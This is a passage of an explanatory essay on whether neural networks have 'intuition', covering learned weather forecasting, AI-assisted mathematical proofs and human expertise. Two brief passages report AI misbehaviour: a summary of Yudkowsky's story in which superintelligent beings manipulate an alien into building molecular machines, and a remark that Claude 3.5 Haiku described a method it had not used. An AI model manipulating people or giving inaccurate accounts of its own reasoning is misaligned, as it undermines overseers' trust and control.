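Weather is a harder test of the conjecture than proteins because it is chaotic and no process of selection made it easy to predict. Forecasters can also compare a machine's learned predictions with a good derivation. A physical forecasting model divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the equations of motion and heat to calculate how each part changes, one short step at a time.

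A learned weather model takes the state of the whole atmosphere as input and predicts its state six or 12 hours later. The program then feeds that prediction back in, so a ten-day forecast in six-hour steps is a chain of 40 predictions. Each prediction replaces many of the smaller steps a physical model would take. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that learned models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than the best physical ones and often forecast everyday weather more accurately.

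The climate scientist Thomas DeWitt calls this "artificial intuition". In *The new AI for science is different*, he compares it to asking someone to study many pairs of weather maps and then draw tomorrow's map by feel. He thinks intuition is usually better used to devise equations or algorithms, whose answers people can check. For forecasts a few days ahead, though, models that learn to predict the weather directly from data are now usually more accurate than the equations.

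Learned models still depend heavily on those equations. Most train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model, and most still need a physical system to estimate the atmosphere's current state. This is another case of amortised inference, in which much of the derivation happens before training starts.

### Removing the strongest cyclones

Sun's team tested whether a learned model can predict storms stronger than any it has seen. They trained NVIDIA's FourCastNet on different selections of weather from 1979 to 2015. For one selection, they removed every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger cyclone, so this removed roughly all storms of Category 3 and above and a quarter of the data. They trained each version five times from different random weights and tested it on Category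 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, though the storms were somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, strong cyclones kept | About the same |
| Strong cyclones removed worldwide | Storms stopped strengthening near the limit of the training data, or weakened |
| Strong cyclones removed from one ocean basin | All storms in that basin strengthened, but forecasts were less accurate than with all the data |

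For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the forecasts from the first two versions reached Category 5 strength, with pressures below 970 hectopascals. Every forecast from the version trained without strong cyclones had Lee weakening at first, and none fell below 980 hectopascals over five days. The output gave no sign of the error. This version matched the others on ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong ones, so the usual tests would not have revealed the problem.

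The training data still included storms outside the tropics with very low pressure, but these didn't help. They get their energy from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released by condensing water, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two. Strong tropical cyclones in another ocean did help, because they work the same way. In a later article, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention similar results for other models, which could forecast extreme rain in a region that had never had it if such rain was common elsewhere.

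FourCastNet had therefore learned something more general than a list of places and storms, but less general than the physics. Even the version trained on all the data violated a basic balance between wind and pressure within about 200 kilometres of a cyclone's centre.

### Record-breaking weather in the 2026 tests

A physical model's equations apply to a record temperature in the same way as to any other, so one might expect learned models to do worse on records. An early 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues found that three learned models did. They predicted too few records, and the more extreme the record, the more they underestimated it.

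Two studies from October 2026 blame much of this on the type of forecast. Training a model to minimise its squared error teaches it to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is an 80% chance of 38 °C tomorrow and a 20% chance of 43 °C, and the record is 40 °C. The best average forecast is

0.8 × 38 + 0.2 × 43 = 39 °C.

The forecast never predicts a record and is four degrees too low whenever one occurs, even though it is based on exactly the right probabilities. A fairer comparison uses ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes.

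*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four learned ensembles with the leading physical one, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on forecasts for 2022 made two to ten days ahead. The learned ensembles did better on heat and cold records in almost every comparison. As records became more extreme, their lead grew for heat but shrank for wind. Their lead also shrank for all kinds of record as forecasts looked further ahead.

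Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, measured how often record heat exceeded every forecast in an ensemble. This happened for 39% to 45% of heat records with the physical ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecast was, and for 9% to 17% with Google's WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physical ensemble's misses to about the same level, but the corrected ensemble predicted records too often.

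Wessel and colleagues found that the uncorrected physical ensemble predicted heat records too rarely, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted the most extreme ones too often. Each study mainly used a different reconstruction of the weather as the truth, and Van Velthoven's team showed that this choice alone can reverse the ranking of some models. Both studies found that the learned ensembles predicted heat better, and Wessel's team confirmed this with measurements from weather stations.

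Cyclone forecasts have improved unevenly. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), the model behind WeatherNext 2 predicted storm positions better than the physical ensemble for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025. However, it predicted peak winds that were too weak, and the physical ensemble's predictions were closer. *TCBench* (2026) finds that most models, both learned and physical, have little or no ability to predict when a cyclone will suddenly intensify, although a model trained specifically on extremes does better.

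These results are consistent with the experiment with the missing cyclones. A record temperature in one town may be normal for summer somewhere else, so a model can apply what it learned from other places, as FourCastNet did between oceans. The 2026 models' training data also included strong cyclones. These studies didn't test whether the models could predict a kind of storm that was missing from the training data for every region.

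The weather results are encouraging for Hassabis's conjecture because they show that a system can have learnable structure without having been shaped by selection. But they also show that a model may learn only the part of that structure its training data covers.

### Reasoning without experiments

A far more capable system might need much less data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, made an influential case for this in his 2008 story *That Alien Message*. Aliens send humanity pictures of their universe, one every ten years. The humans, who are smarter than people today and think much faster than the aliens, work out the basics of alien physics from the first few pictures. They later solve the aliens' version of protein folding in about a century and trick an alien into mixing vials that arrive by post, which lets them build molecular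 machines. By then, only three days have passed for the aliens since they began talking to the humans.

Yudkowsky argues that people use very little of the information they receive. On average, one bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Twenty bits could therefore be enough to pick out one possibility in a million, and a short video contains millions of bits. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

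A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal replies that most of those bits are irrelevant to the question. After 2,000 frames of a falling apple, another frame adds almost no information. In Newton's theory, two apples attract each other, but the force between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is only about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds it would move each apple about a millionth of a millimetre, and a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. The video would show both apples falling at the same rate, which fits many simpler theories. To illustrate this, titotal shows readers a picture of an apple and another of grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics made without any law of gravity.

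Yudkowsky claimed only that a superintelligence would have general relativity under consideration, and it might well think of the equations. But it would have no good reason to prefer them over other theories. According to titotal, having a good reason requires observations suited to the question, and often equipment built to isolate one unknown at a time.

The same dispute arises over molecular machines. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* argues that even a superintelligence would need good laboratories and many failed prototypes. An engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because other people have already tested every component, but nobody has tested components for self-replicating molecular machines. Yudkowsky replied that the same reasoning would have led people in 2008 to rule out solving protein folding. He had himself thought folding was the hardest step,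 and had claimed only that a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold if they were chosen to be predictable.

AlphaFold shows that pessimists underestimated what machines could learn about proteins. It is weaker evidence that machines can reason without experiments, because it learned from the results of decades of laboratory work. Even in Yudkowsky's story, the humans read the aliens' physics papers before solving protein folding.

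A system given no known protein structures could still learn a lot from protein sequences, since mutations that tend to occur together suggest which residues touch. If it had only the laws of physics, it would face an enormous calculation. Suppose a program describes each electron's position using a grid with ten points in each direction, or 1,000 points. An exact description of the 28 electrons in one sodium atom and one chlorine atom then needs up to 1,000²⁸ = 10⁸⁴ numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists use approximations that need far less computation and are often accurate, and a superintelligence would probably find better ones. But each approximation adds some error, and it can be hard to know how much without a measurement.

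Yudkowsky's strongest point is that a designer can choose which problem to solve. Evolution kept proteins that fold reliably, and an engineer could likewise use only parts whose behaviour is easy to predict, so the worst case would matter much less.

Even so, small uncertainties add up in a complicated design, just as small error rates do in a long chain of steps. If a machine depends on 100 untested predictions, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 0.6%. Backup parts and wide safety margins would make the machine more likely to work despite some wrong predictions, but experiments would help far more. If the designer could test each part separately and replace the failures, with the same chance of success each time, getting 100 working parts would take about 105 attempts on average.

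## Guessing and proving in mathematics

A mathematician can settle a guess by reasoning alone, whereas an engineer usually has to test one with an experiment. How much reasoning a mathematical guess requires depends on whether it is a solution, a statement or a method of proof.

A solution can be hard to find but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes most people a while, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. But no list of examples can prove a statement about all whole numbers. In 1919 George Pólya suggested that, however far you count past 1, at least half of the numbers so far have an odd number of prime factors. (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, while 6 has two.) The first exception comes at 906,150,257. To show that such a statement is true, mathematicians need a proof, a derivation that covers every case.

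A single exception can disprove a general statement. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns functions that move each point of a space to another point using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches the space near a point. According to the conjecture, if this number is the same everywhere and isn't zero, another function of the same kind can undo the move. For example, the function that moves (x, y) to (x + y², y) has a determinant of 1 everywhere, and moving (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it.

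In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted on X a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that he found it using Anthropic's model Claude Fable. The counterexample is a function in three dimensions whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it has no inverse because it sends several points to the same place. It is 216 characters long, according to Human Progress. Checking it takes one determinant and a few substitutions, and Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* notes that its brevity made this easy for other mathematicians. The two-dimensional case remains open.

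Other counterexamples need a proof as well. Suppose you place n points on a flat surface and count the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured that the largest possible count grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. The arrangements exist for infinitely many values of n, so nobody can check them all one at a time, and so the model had to prove that they work. According to Quanta Magazine, 10,000 OpenAI agents found in September that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", meaning that some quantity in the flow becomes infinite. OpenAI supplied a formal proof in Lean.

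### Balls in a high-dimensional box

People learn geometry from objects in two and three dimensions, and their intuition fails in higher ones. A point in n dimensions is a list of n numbers, called coordinates. A box with sides of length 4, centred at zero, contains every point whose coordinates all lie between −2 and 2. In two dimensions, four discs of radius 1 fit in the box, with a small gap in the middle. Eight balls of radius 1 fit in three dimensions, and 2ⁿ fit in n dimensions, each centred at a point whose coordinates are all 1 or −1.

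How large a ball fits in the gap between them? By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance from the middle of the box to the centre of any of the other balls is

√(1² + 1² + … + 1²) = √n.

That ball's own radius takes up 1 of this distance, so the ball in the middle has radius √n − 1.

| Dimensions | Balls of radius 1 | Radius of the middle ball |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 |
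| 9 | 512 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.16 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 9 |

The walls are always 2 units from the middle, so the middle ball touches them in nine dimensions and pokes out of the box in ten, even though other balls surround it. From 1,206 dimensions on, it has a larger volume than the box. The corners are farther away than most people imagine. They lie 2√n from the middle, which is 20 units in 100 dimensions, and the surrounding balls move outwards with them as n grows.

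A language model's feel for high-dimensional shapes depends on whether its training rewarded correct judgments about them. The model represents each token internally as a list of thousands of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, but this doesn't imply that it has a better feel for such shapes than people do. The activity of a human brain is also a point in a space with billions of dimensions, one for each neuron, yet people can't picture a four-dimensional cube. A network's internal numbers can stand for rhymes or chess squares, and processing them doesn't require any knowledge of the space they form.

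Training could do that, and one could test for the result by asking a model for quick answers about unfamiliar shapes, with no written reasoning. The ball puzzle would be a poor test because it is famous and a model may have memorized the answer.

Neural networks can be useful in high dimensions. In *Solving high-dimensional partial differential equations using deep learning* (2018), Jiequn Han, Arnulf Jentzen and Weinan E studied equations such as one for the value of a financial contract that depends on the prices of 100 assets. A grid with ten possible prices for each asset would have 10¹⁰⁰ points, too many for any computer to work through. Han, Jentzen and E instead simulated random price movements and trained networks to estimate how the contract's value responds to each price. Their estimate of the contract's value for one set of starting prices was within 0.5% of a value calculated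 by another method. They got it by fitting the networks to random samples, which doesn't require picturing the 100-dimensional space.

AI has also produced new theorems in high-dimensional geometry. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes results by an early version of GPT-6 Astra, including a new upper limit on how densely equal balls can fill a space with many dimensions. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* calls this the first improvement to a major limit since 1978. Another result concerns convex shapes (shapes without dents) whose centre of mass is the only grid point inside them. The largest such shape in the plane is a triangle with an area of 4.5, and Astra determined the largest volume in every dimension. Both results come with formal proofs, so they show that Astra can reason about these spaces. They aren't evidence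 that it has a geometric sense, because algebra works the same way in 1,000 dimensions as in three.

### Two kinds of learned guess

A network can also help people guess a statement. For *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies, Veličković and colleagues at DeepMind worked with mathematicians who study knots, which are closed loops in space. A knot can be described by its signature σ, a whole number calculated from a drawing of the knot, or by measurements of the space around it, such as the volume of that space. Nobody knew of a close connection between the signature and these measurements.

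The researchers trained a network to predict the signature from the measurements, and it did far better than chance, so some connection had to exist. They then examined which inputs affected the prediction most and found that three did nearly all the work. The mathematicians András Juhász and Marc Lackenby combined these three into a single number, the slope, and conjectured that

|2σ − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

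for some constants c₁ and c₂ and every knot of the relevant kind. Several large sets of knots agreed with this, but it was false. The mathematicians themselves constructed exceptions from a special family of braids. They then proved a corrected version:

|2σ − slope| ≤ c × volume / r³.

Here r is the injectivity radius, which is small when the space around the knot contains a very short loop. If r falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the permitted difference grows a thousandfold. Few ordinary knots have a very small r, so there was almost no sign in the network's training data that the formula needed it. The people who relied on the network found the exceptions only by reasoning about what could go wrong.

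The computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in a review of the paper that the network contributed little and that ordinary statistics would probably have been enough. The network did indicate that a pattern existed and which measurements to look at, but people wrote the formula, refuted it, corrected it and proved the result.

Alberto Alfarano, François Charton and Amaury Hayat (2024) went further in *Global Lyapunov functions*, in which a transformer guesses a complete solution. A Lyapunov function shows that a system will settle down. It works like the height of a ball rolling in a bowl with friction, which tends to fall until the ball rests at the bottom. Suppose two quantities change at the rates

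x′ = y − x³ and y′ = −x − y³.

It isn't obvious whether they settle at zero. But someone who guesses V = x² + y² can calculate how V changes:

V′ = 2x(y − x³) + 2y(−x − y³) = −2x⁴ − 2y⁴.

The time derivative of the Lyapunov function V is negative everywhere except at zero, so V keeps falling and the system settles. Nobody knows a general method for finding such a function, although checking a proposed one is often routine.

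Alfarano, Charton and Hayat created training examples by choosing a function V first and then constructing a system that it fits, much as a teacher can set a factoring exercise by multiplying two primes. On new random systems, their model found a valid function for roughly one in ten. The rate is low, but the standard solver for systems built from powers of the variables succeeded about a tenth as often. Many of the random systems may also be unstable, in which case no such function exists.

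### Joining a network to a checker

A program can combine a neural network's guesses with a checker that rejects the bad ones. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which Trinh, Wu and colleagues described in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024), does this for school competition problems. Its deduction engine applies the rules of geometry and lists everything that follows from the given facts, and its language model suggests additions to the diagram.

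In a triangle ABC with AB equal to AC, one can prove that the angles at B and C are equal by adding the midpoint D of BC. The triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, so their corresponding angles are equal. The proof is routine once D is in the diagram, but there is no rule for choosing D from the infinitely many points one could add.

When AlphaGeometry's deduction engine gets stuck, a language model suggests a new point or line and the engine tries again. The language model learned which additions help from 100 million artificial problems, without human solutions. The engine alone solved 14 of 30 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and the full program solved 25. An average gold medallist would have solved about 26. The language model's suggestions are much like what people call intuition, but a bad one only wastes time, because every step of the finished proof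 comes from the engine.

AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, applies the same division of labour to other kinds of mathematics. Its network proposes the next steps of a proof in Lean, and a tree search like AlphaGo Zero's explores them. Lean rejects any step that breaks a rule. A separate model translated about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million formal statements for AlphaProof to practise on, and the network learned from the proofs and disproofs it found. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof and a newer AlphaGeometry together scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof spent days generating variants and training on them before it found a proof.

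Lean provides the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition. It also removes the need to trust that intuition, because a completed Lean proof is correct however it was found. By contrast, a chess network's top-ranked move may be a mistake, and a protein may not have the shape a model predicts.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. One way to measure this is to go through the numbers up to X and add log p for every power of a prime p. Up to 10, the powers are 2, 4, 8, 3, 9, 5 and 7, so the total is

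3 log 2 + 2 log 3 + log 5 + log 7 ≈ 7.8.

For X = 1,000,000, the total is about 999,587, which is 413 less than X. The hypothesis implies that the difference never grows much faster than √X, which here is 1,000. The usual form of the hypothesis is that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line.

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers a broader version, the generalised Riemann hypothesis. He published a formal proof in Lean with a short letter describing how they found it.

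The proof builds on an argument by Sergei Stepanov about a simpler relative of the hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov limits how many solutions an equation can have by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. The number of repeats is called the zero's multiplicity. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution is a zero of multiplicity ten, there can be at most 100 solutions. Mathematicians find multiplicity by differentiating the polynomial, but nobody knew how to do anything similar with whole numbers.

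Alpöge says that an argument OpenAI had published helped start the work, and that he "immediately recognized it as Stepanov without multiplicity". He then steered Claude towards a setting that resembled a simpler problem in which two new ideas worked together. In this setting, multiplicity could come from chaining theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts for a sum up to X, or 1,000 lifts for a sum up to a million.

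| Contribution | Who made it | What kind of step it was |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing Stepanov's method in OpenAI's argument | Alpöge | Recognition |
| Choosing a setting that resembled the simpler problem | Alpöge | Analogy |
| Proposing a chain of √X lifts | Claude | A guess, or the result of a calculation that Alpöge doesn't describe |
| Working out the technical parts | Mostly Claude | Derivation |

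Alpöge had spent years learning the tools he thought the problem might need, so his contributions fit Simon's account of intuition. He calls Claude's suggestion astonishing, then adds, "And yet, what else could it be?" People often react this way to good ideas, but the reaction doesn't show how Claude arrived at this one, and Claude may have written pages of failed attempts first.

They also had a sign that they were on the right track before they had a proof. Alpöge writes that once they obtained multiplicity two, he knew they were going to win, because more lifts would give more multiplicity. This prediction from one small case turned out to be right.

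The timeline in the letter starts on 6 October. It ends 41 days later, on 16 November, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Claude compiled the timeline afterwards, and Alpöge warns that he is partly paraphrasing Claude's summaries of mathematics he doesn't yet know well. The letter is therefore better evidence about Alpöge's ideas than about Claude's.

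Few people sensed that a proof was close. Mowshowitz notes that the forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was still 2035 just before the announcement. When someone asked Claude how likely such an effort was to succeed within 40 days, it put the chance at 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Neither people nor Claude had much feedback on how AI does with problems like this, so neither met Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition.

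### Seventeen million lines

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes how mathematicians checked the Lean archive, which has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. They could skip most of it, but someone had to read the five main theorems to make sure they state the right hypothesis, because Lean checks only that a proof establishes the theorem as written. Rubinstein also had the files scanned for hidden assumptions and confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

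Lean's kernel, the small program that decides whether a step is valid, accepted every file. A second, independently written kernel accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems rest on. Other mathematicians ran their own checks. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the Lean community as having "full confidence" in the proof one day after its announcement.

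Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks the archive is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written, but its length doesn't measure how much insight the proof took. Anthropic describes how Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. The main ideas already existed, and the work was almost all derivation.

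Alpöge wrote that his intuition "insists" the Riemann proof will become much simpler. Five days after his announcement, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic released a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. It proves the same five theorems, and six kernels accepted it. This supports Alpöge's hunch about the proof's length, but Sernau's team rewrote the existing proof, so a simpler underlying argument may not have been found yet.

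### Prime gaps of at most 186

Some primes are only 2 apart, such as 11 and 13. Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many such pairs. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 70 million apart, and by 2014 other mathematicians had reduced this bound to 246. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a bound of 186 in September 2026.

The method starts with a pattern of positions, such as n, n + 2 and n + 6, which gives the primes 11, 13 and 17 when n is 11. The pattern n, n + 2, n + 4 is unsuitable because one of the three numbers is always divisible by 3. Mathematicians try to prove that a suitable pattern contains at least two primes for infinitely many values of n. If so, those primes are no further apart than the width of the pattern. The narrowest suitable pattern has a width of 246 with 50 positions, 188 with 41 and 186 with 40. Lowering the bound on the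 gap from 188 to 186 therefore requires a proof that works with 40 positions instead of 41.

To prove that two primes occur, mathematicians give each n a weight that favours values likely to produce primes. They then have to calculate the total effect of these weights, so they can only use weights they are able to analyse, even if others would work better.

In the interview *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读* (韩, 2026), Weijie Su, a statistician at OpenAI, explains how Astra got around part of this limit. The calculation combines two groups of divisors, and the combined numbers have to split into factors of convenient sizes. Astra proposed a new condition under which small prime factors in one group make room for larger ones in the other, so the combined numbers still split as needed. This allowed a wider choice of weights, and Astra then searched numerically for good ones.

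Su began on 15 August with an internal version of the model. The model soon improved 246 to 240 and then to 188, but the last step, to 186, took the most work. Su says he gave only simple prompts, that a new idea of this kind was beyond his expertise, and that Astra came up with it independently. He was most impressed by how Astra moved back and forth between deriving, programming, calculating and checking, which he compares to how researchers form an idea and then revise it.

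The new condition is the part most like an insight, though it arose within a method people had developed for years. The rest was derivation and numerical search. Su doesn't consider 186 a major breakthrough, because the main obstacle to reaching 2 remains. He expected the record to fall quickly. *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026), a manuscript that Astra wrote with prompts from the mathematician Romyar Sharifi, has the same date as Su's announcement.

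Unlike the Riemann proof, the formal proof of 186 is incomplete. It assumes two earlier theorems and a set of numerical bounds, and separate high-precision programs check the bounds.

### The guesses that failed

Published successes make AI's guesses look better than they are. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros covered by the Riemann hypothesis lie on the line it predicts, up from 41.6%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Claude first tried 650 ideas that didn't work. A person with only one of Claude's ideas would therefore probably have failed.

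In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models the same 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. Astra succeeded on two problems (3%). If it had spent the full budget on every problem, each success would have cost about $10,000.

OpenAI estimates that the tokens needed to find its ten results would have cost roughly $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had tried without success. OpenAI did publish Astra's account of how it arrived at each proof, which Willison describes as a reconstruction from unpublished reasoning. Such accounts may be inaccurate. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, once described a method it hadn't used when explaining how it added numbers.

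The available evidence suggests that these systems find proofs by making many guesses and rejecting most of them. They may well guess better than people do, but they can succeed even when a single guess rarely works, because checking each guess is reliable and takes little computation.

### Ramanujan and insights that resist splitting

The best-known example of mathematical intuition is Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras with little formal training. In 1913 he sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy pages of formulas, mostly without proofs. Some were so strange that Hardy thought they had to be true, because nobody could have had the imagination to invent them. Hardy later wrote that Ramanujan reached his results "by a process of mingled argument, intuition, and induction" and couldn't explain that process coherently.

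Ramanujan may have carried out long derivations that nobody else saw. Paper was expensive, so he worked on a slate, wiped it clean and copied mainly the results into his notebooks. He had also learned much of his mathematics from a book that listed thousands of results with little or no proof. Later mathematicians, above all Bruce Berndt, worked through the notebooks and proved nearly all of the results, usually without knowing how Ramanujan had found them.

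Ramanujan could also be badly wrong. His letters included formulas for the number of primes that he believed to be far more accurate than they are. Hardy explained that Ramanujan's theory of primes would have been right if the zeta function had no complex zeros, which are the zeros the Riemann hypothesis is about. These zeros affect the count so slightly at first that calculations with small numbers barely reveal the error. Ramanujan's intuition had worked brilliantly for identities, which he could test numerically, but numerical tests were much weaker for primes.

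Ramanujan's work is a useful test of factored cognition, the idea in AI research that people or machines can do difficult thinking by splitting it into small, mostly independent tasks. If this is right, a team of limited workers could eventually match an exceptional thinker, and a supervisor could check each piece. A sceptic might object that some insights can't be divided this way. A thousand competent mathematicians, each given one page of Ramanujan's problem, might never find his formula, because only someone who sees how the pages fit together would recognise its value.

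The objection is much weaker for checking results than for discovering them. Lean breaks any complete proof into steps so simple that a small program can verify them, and this worked even for the enormous Riemann proof. If Ramanujan's formulas have proofs, a computer can check those proofs too, however he found the formulas.

Discovery is harder to divide up because a good idea may prove useful only after a long derivation. Nobody could have confirmed Claude's suggested chain of √X lifts just by looking at it. As in protein folding, a search is much easier when a partly correct answer shows some sign of being on the right track. Alpöge and Claude got such a sign when they obtained multiplicity two. Researchers can divide up a search when such partial successes are common, and how common they are probably varies by problem.

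Some judgments also can't be checked by a proof. Alpöge praises the "taste" of the people at OpenAI who chose which problems to attempt. Su thinks AI has had less effect on statistics and applied mathematics, where people first have to decide what question to ask, whether the data can answer it and which assumptions are realistic. An AI can solve one part of such a problem perfectly and still not answer the original question.

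### Proof without understanding

Mathematicians have argued since at least 1976 about proofs that nobody can take in. That year, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. William Thurston thought that people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and later wrote that the controversy had little to do with doubts about its truth. He saw mathematicians' real job as advancing human understanding, of which proofs are only a part.

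The Riemann proof has revived this debate on a larger scale. Alpöge released the proof before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. He had Claude write out a version in ordinary language, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. Its first theorem started from the fact that a number different from ½ is either larger or smaller than ½. He decided that publishing this version would be inappropriate, and says he will do his best to understand the proof and explain it properly.

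The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that formal verification alone doesn't satisfy the prize rules. Mathematicians also have to understand the proof, and it has to gain broad acceptance.

Understanding a machine's proof has practical uses beyond knowing that it is correct. Someone who understands a proof can tell which parts are essential, shorten it and judge what else the method might solve. Alpöge expects the same approach to settle a still more general hypothesis, and seeing why it might requires understanding the proof. In D'Alessandro and Stevens's terms, nobody yet has a mature intuition for this part of mathematics.

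AI is also helping to produce that understanding. Within two days of the announcement, Rubinstein posted a 265-page guide, written with Claude and two other AI systems. It explains the proof for the original hypothesis in the language of classical number theory. The guide is still incomplete because it relies on 13 intermediate claims that it doesn't prove outright. However, the Lean archive already guarantees the final result.

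Mathematicians disagree about what this means for their profession. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks it may be mathematics' "Move 37", the moment when people realised that AI had overtaken them. The name comes from a move by AlphaGo that startled professional Go players. CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026) suggests that mathematicians could adapt by spending less time solving problems and more time digesting solutions. Su expects them to put more effort into choosing problems, building models and verifying results.

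## How well intuition describes machine cognition

The claim that neural networks have intuition usually relies on an analogy with human experts:

1. An expert's intuition is fast recognition, learned from experience.
2. A forward pass is also fast recognition, learned from examples.
3. A network that answers in one forward pass therefore answers by intuition.
4. Written reasoning adds deliberation, because a language model can use it to check and extend its first answer.

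This argument has practical consequences, because someone who accepts it will expect machines to succeed and fail roughly where human experts do.

### Dreyfus on expertise without rules

Hubert Dreyfus provides the best support for the analogy, even though he criticized early AI. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described how learners move from rules to intuition in five stages. A new driver changes gear at a speed the instructor specified. With practice, the driver also listens to the engine, and an expert changes gear without thinking of a rule.

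Dreyfus argued that rules alone can't explain such skill, because applying them takes judgment. A driver told to slow down for sharp bends must still judge which bends are sharp. A second rule could define sharpness, but the driver would then have to judge when that rule applies, and the answer might change on a wet road. If applying every rule required another rule, nobody could act.

The brothers also asked Julio Kaplan, an international master, to add up numbers read aloud about once a second while playing chess at five seconds a move. Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This is one player's result, but it suggests that strong play doesn't need much conscious analysis.

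Dreyfus mainly criticized programs in which engineers had written down an expert's rules. Neural networks learn from examples instead, and they did well at Go and at predicting protein structure, where hand-written rules had done much worse. If human expertise isn't rule-following, a network's lack of written rules is no reason to deny that it has expertise.

Dreyfus's argument shows only that people can't consult a rule for every step, but a system can follow a rule without consulting it, as a pocket calculator does. The neonatal nurses Klein's colleagues interviewed also relied on cues they couldn't state at first. An expert's brain may therefore carry out rules that the expert isn't aware of.

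Dreyfus took neural networks more seriously than he had taken earlier AI, but doubted that they would generalise as people do. Any set of examples fits many patterns, and he thought a network might not pick the ones people find relevant unless it had a human-like body and human needs. Some superhuman Go programs lose games because they misjudge groups of stones that form a ring, which partly supports his doubt.

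### Mistakes that looked human

If networks have something like human intuition, they might make the same mistakes as people. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, tested this with 150 new puzzles similar to the one about the bat and the ball. One asks when a cave was half full if a colony of bats doubles every day and fills it in 60 days. The answer is after 59 days, though it is tempting to say 30.

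| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 455 people | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 (2022) | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

Smaller and older models mostly gave wrong answers other than the tempting ones. GPT-1, for instance, replied "a lot". The tempting answers became common only once models understood the questions, and later nearly disappeared.

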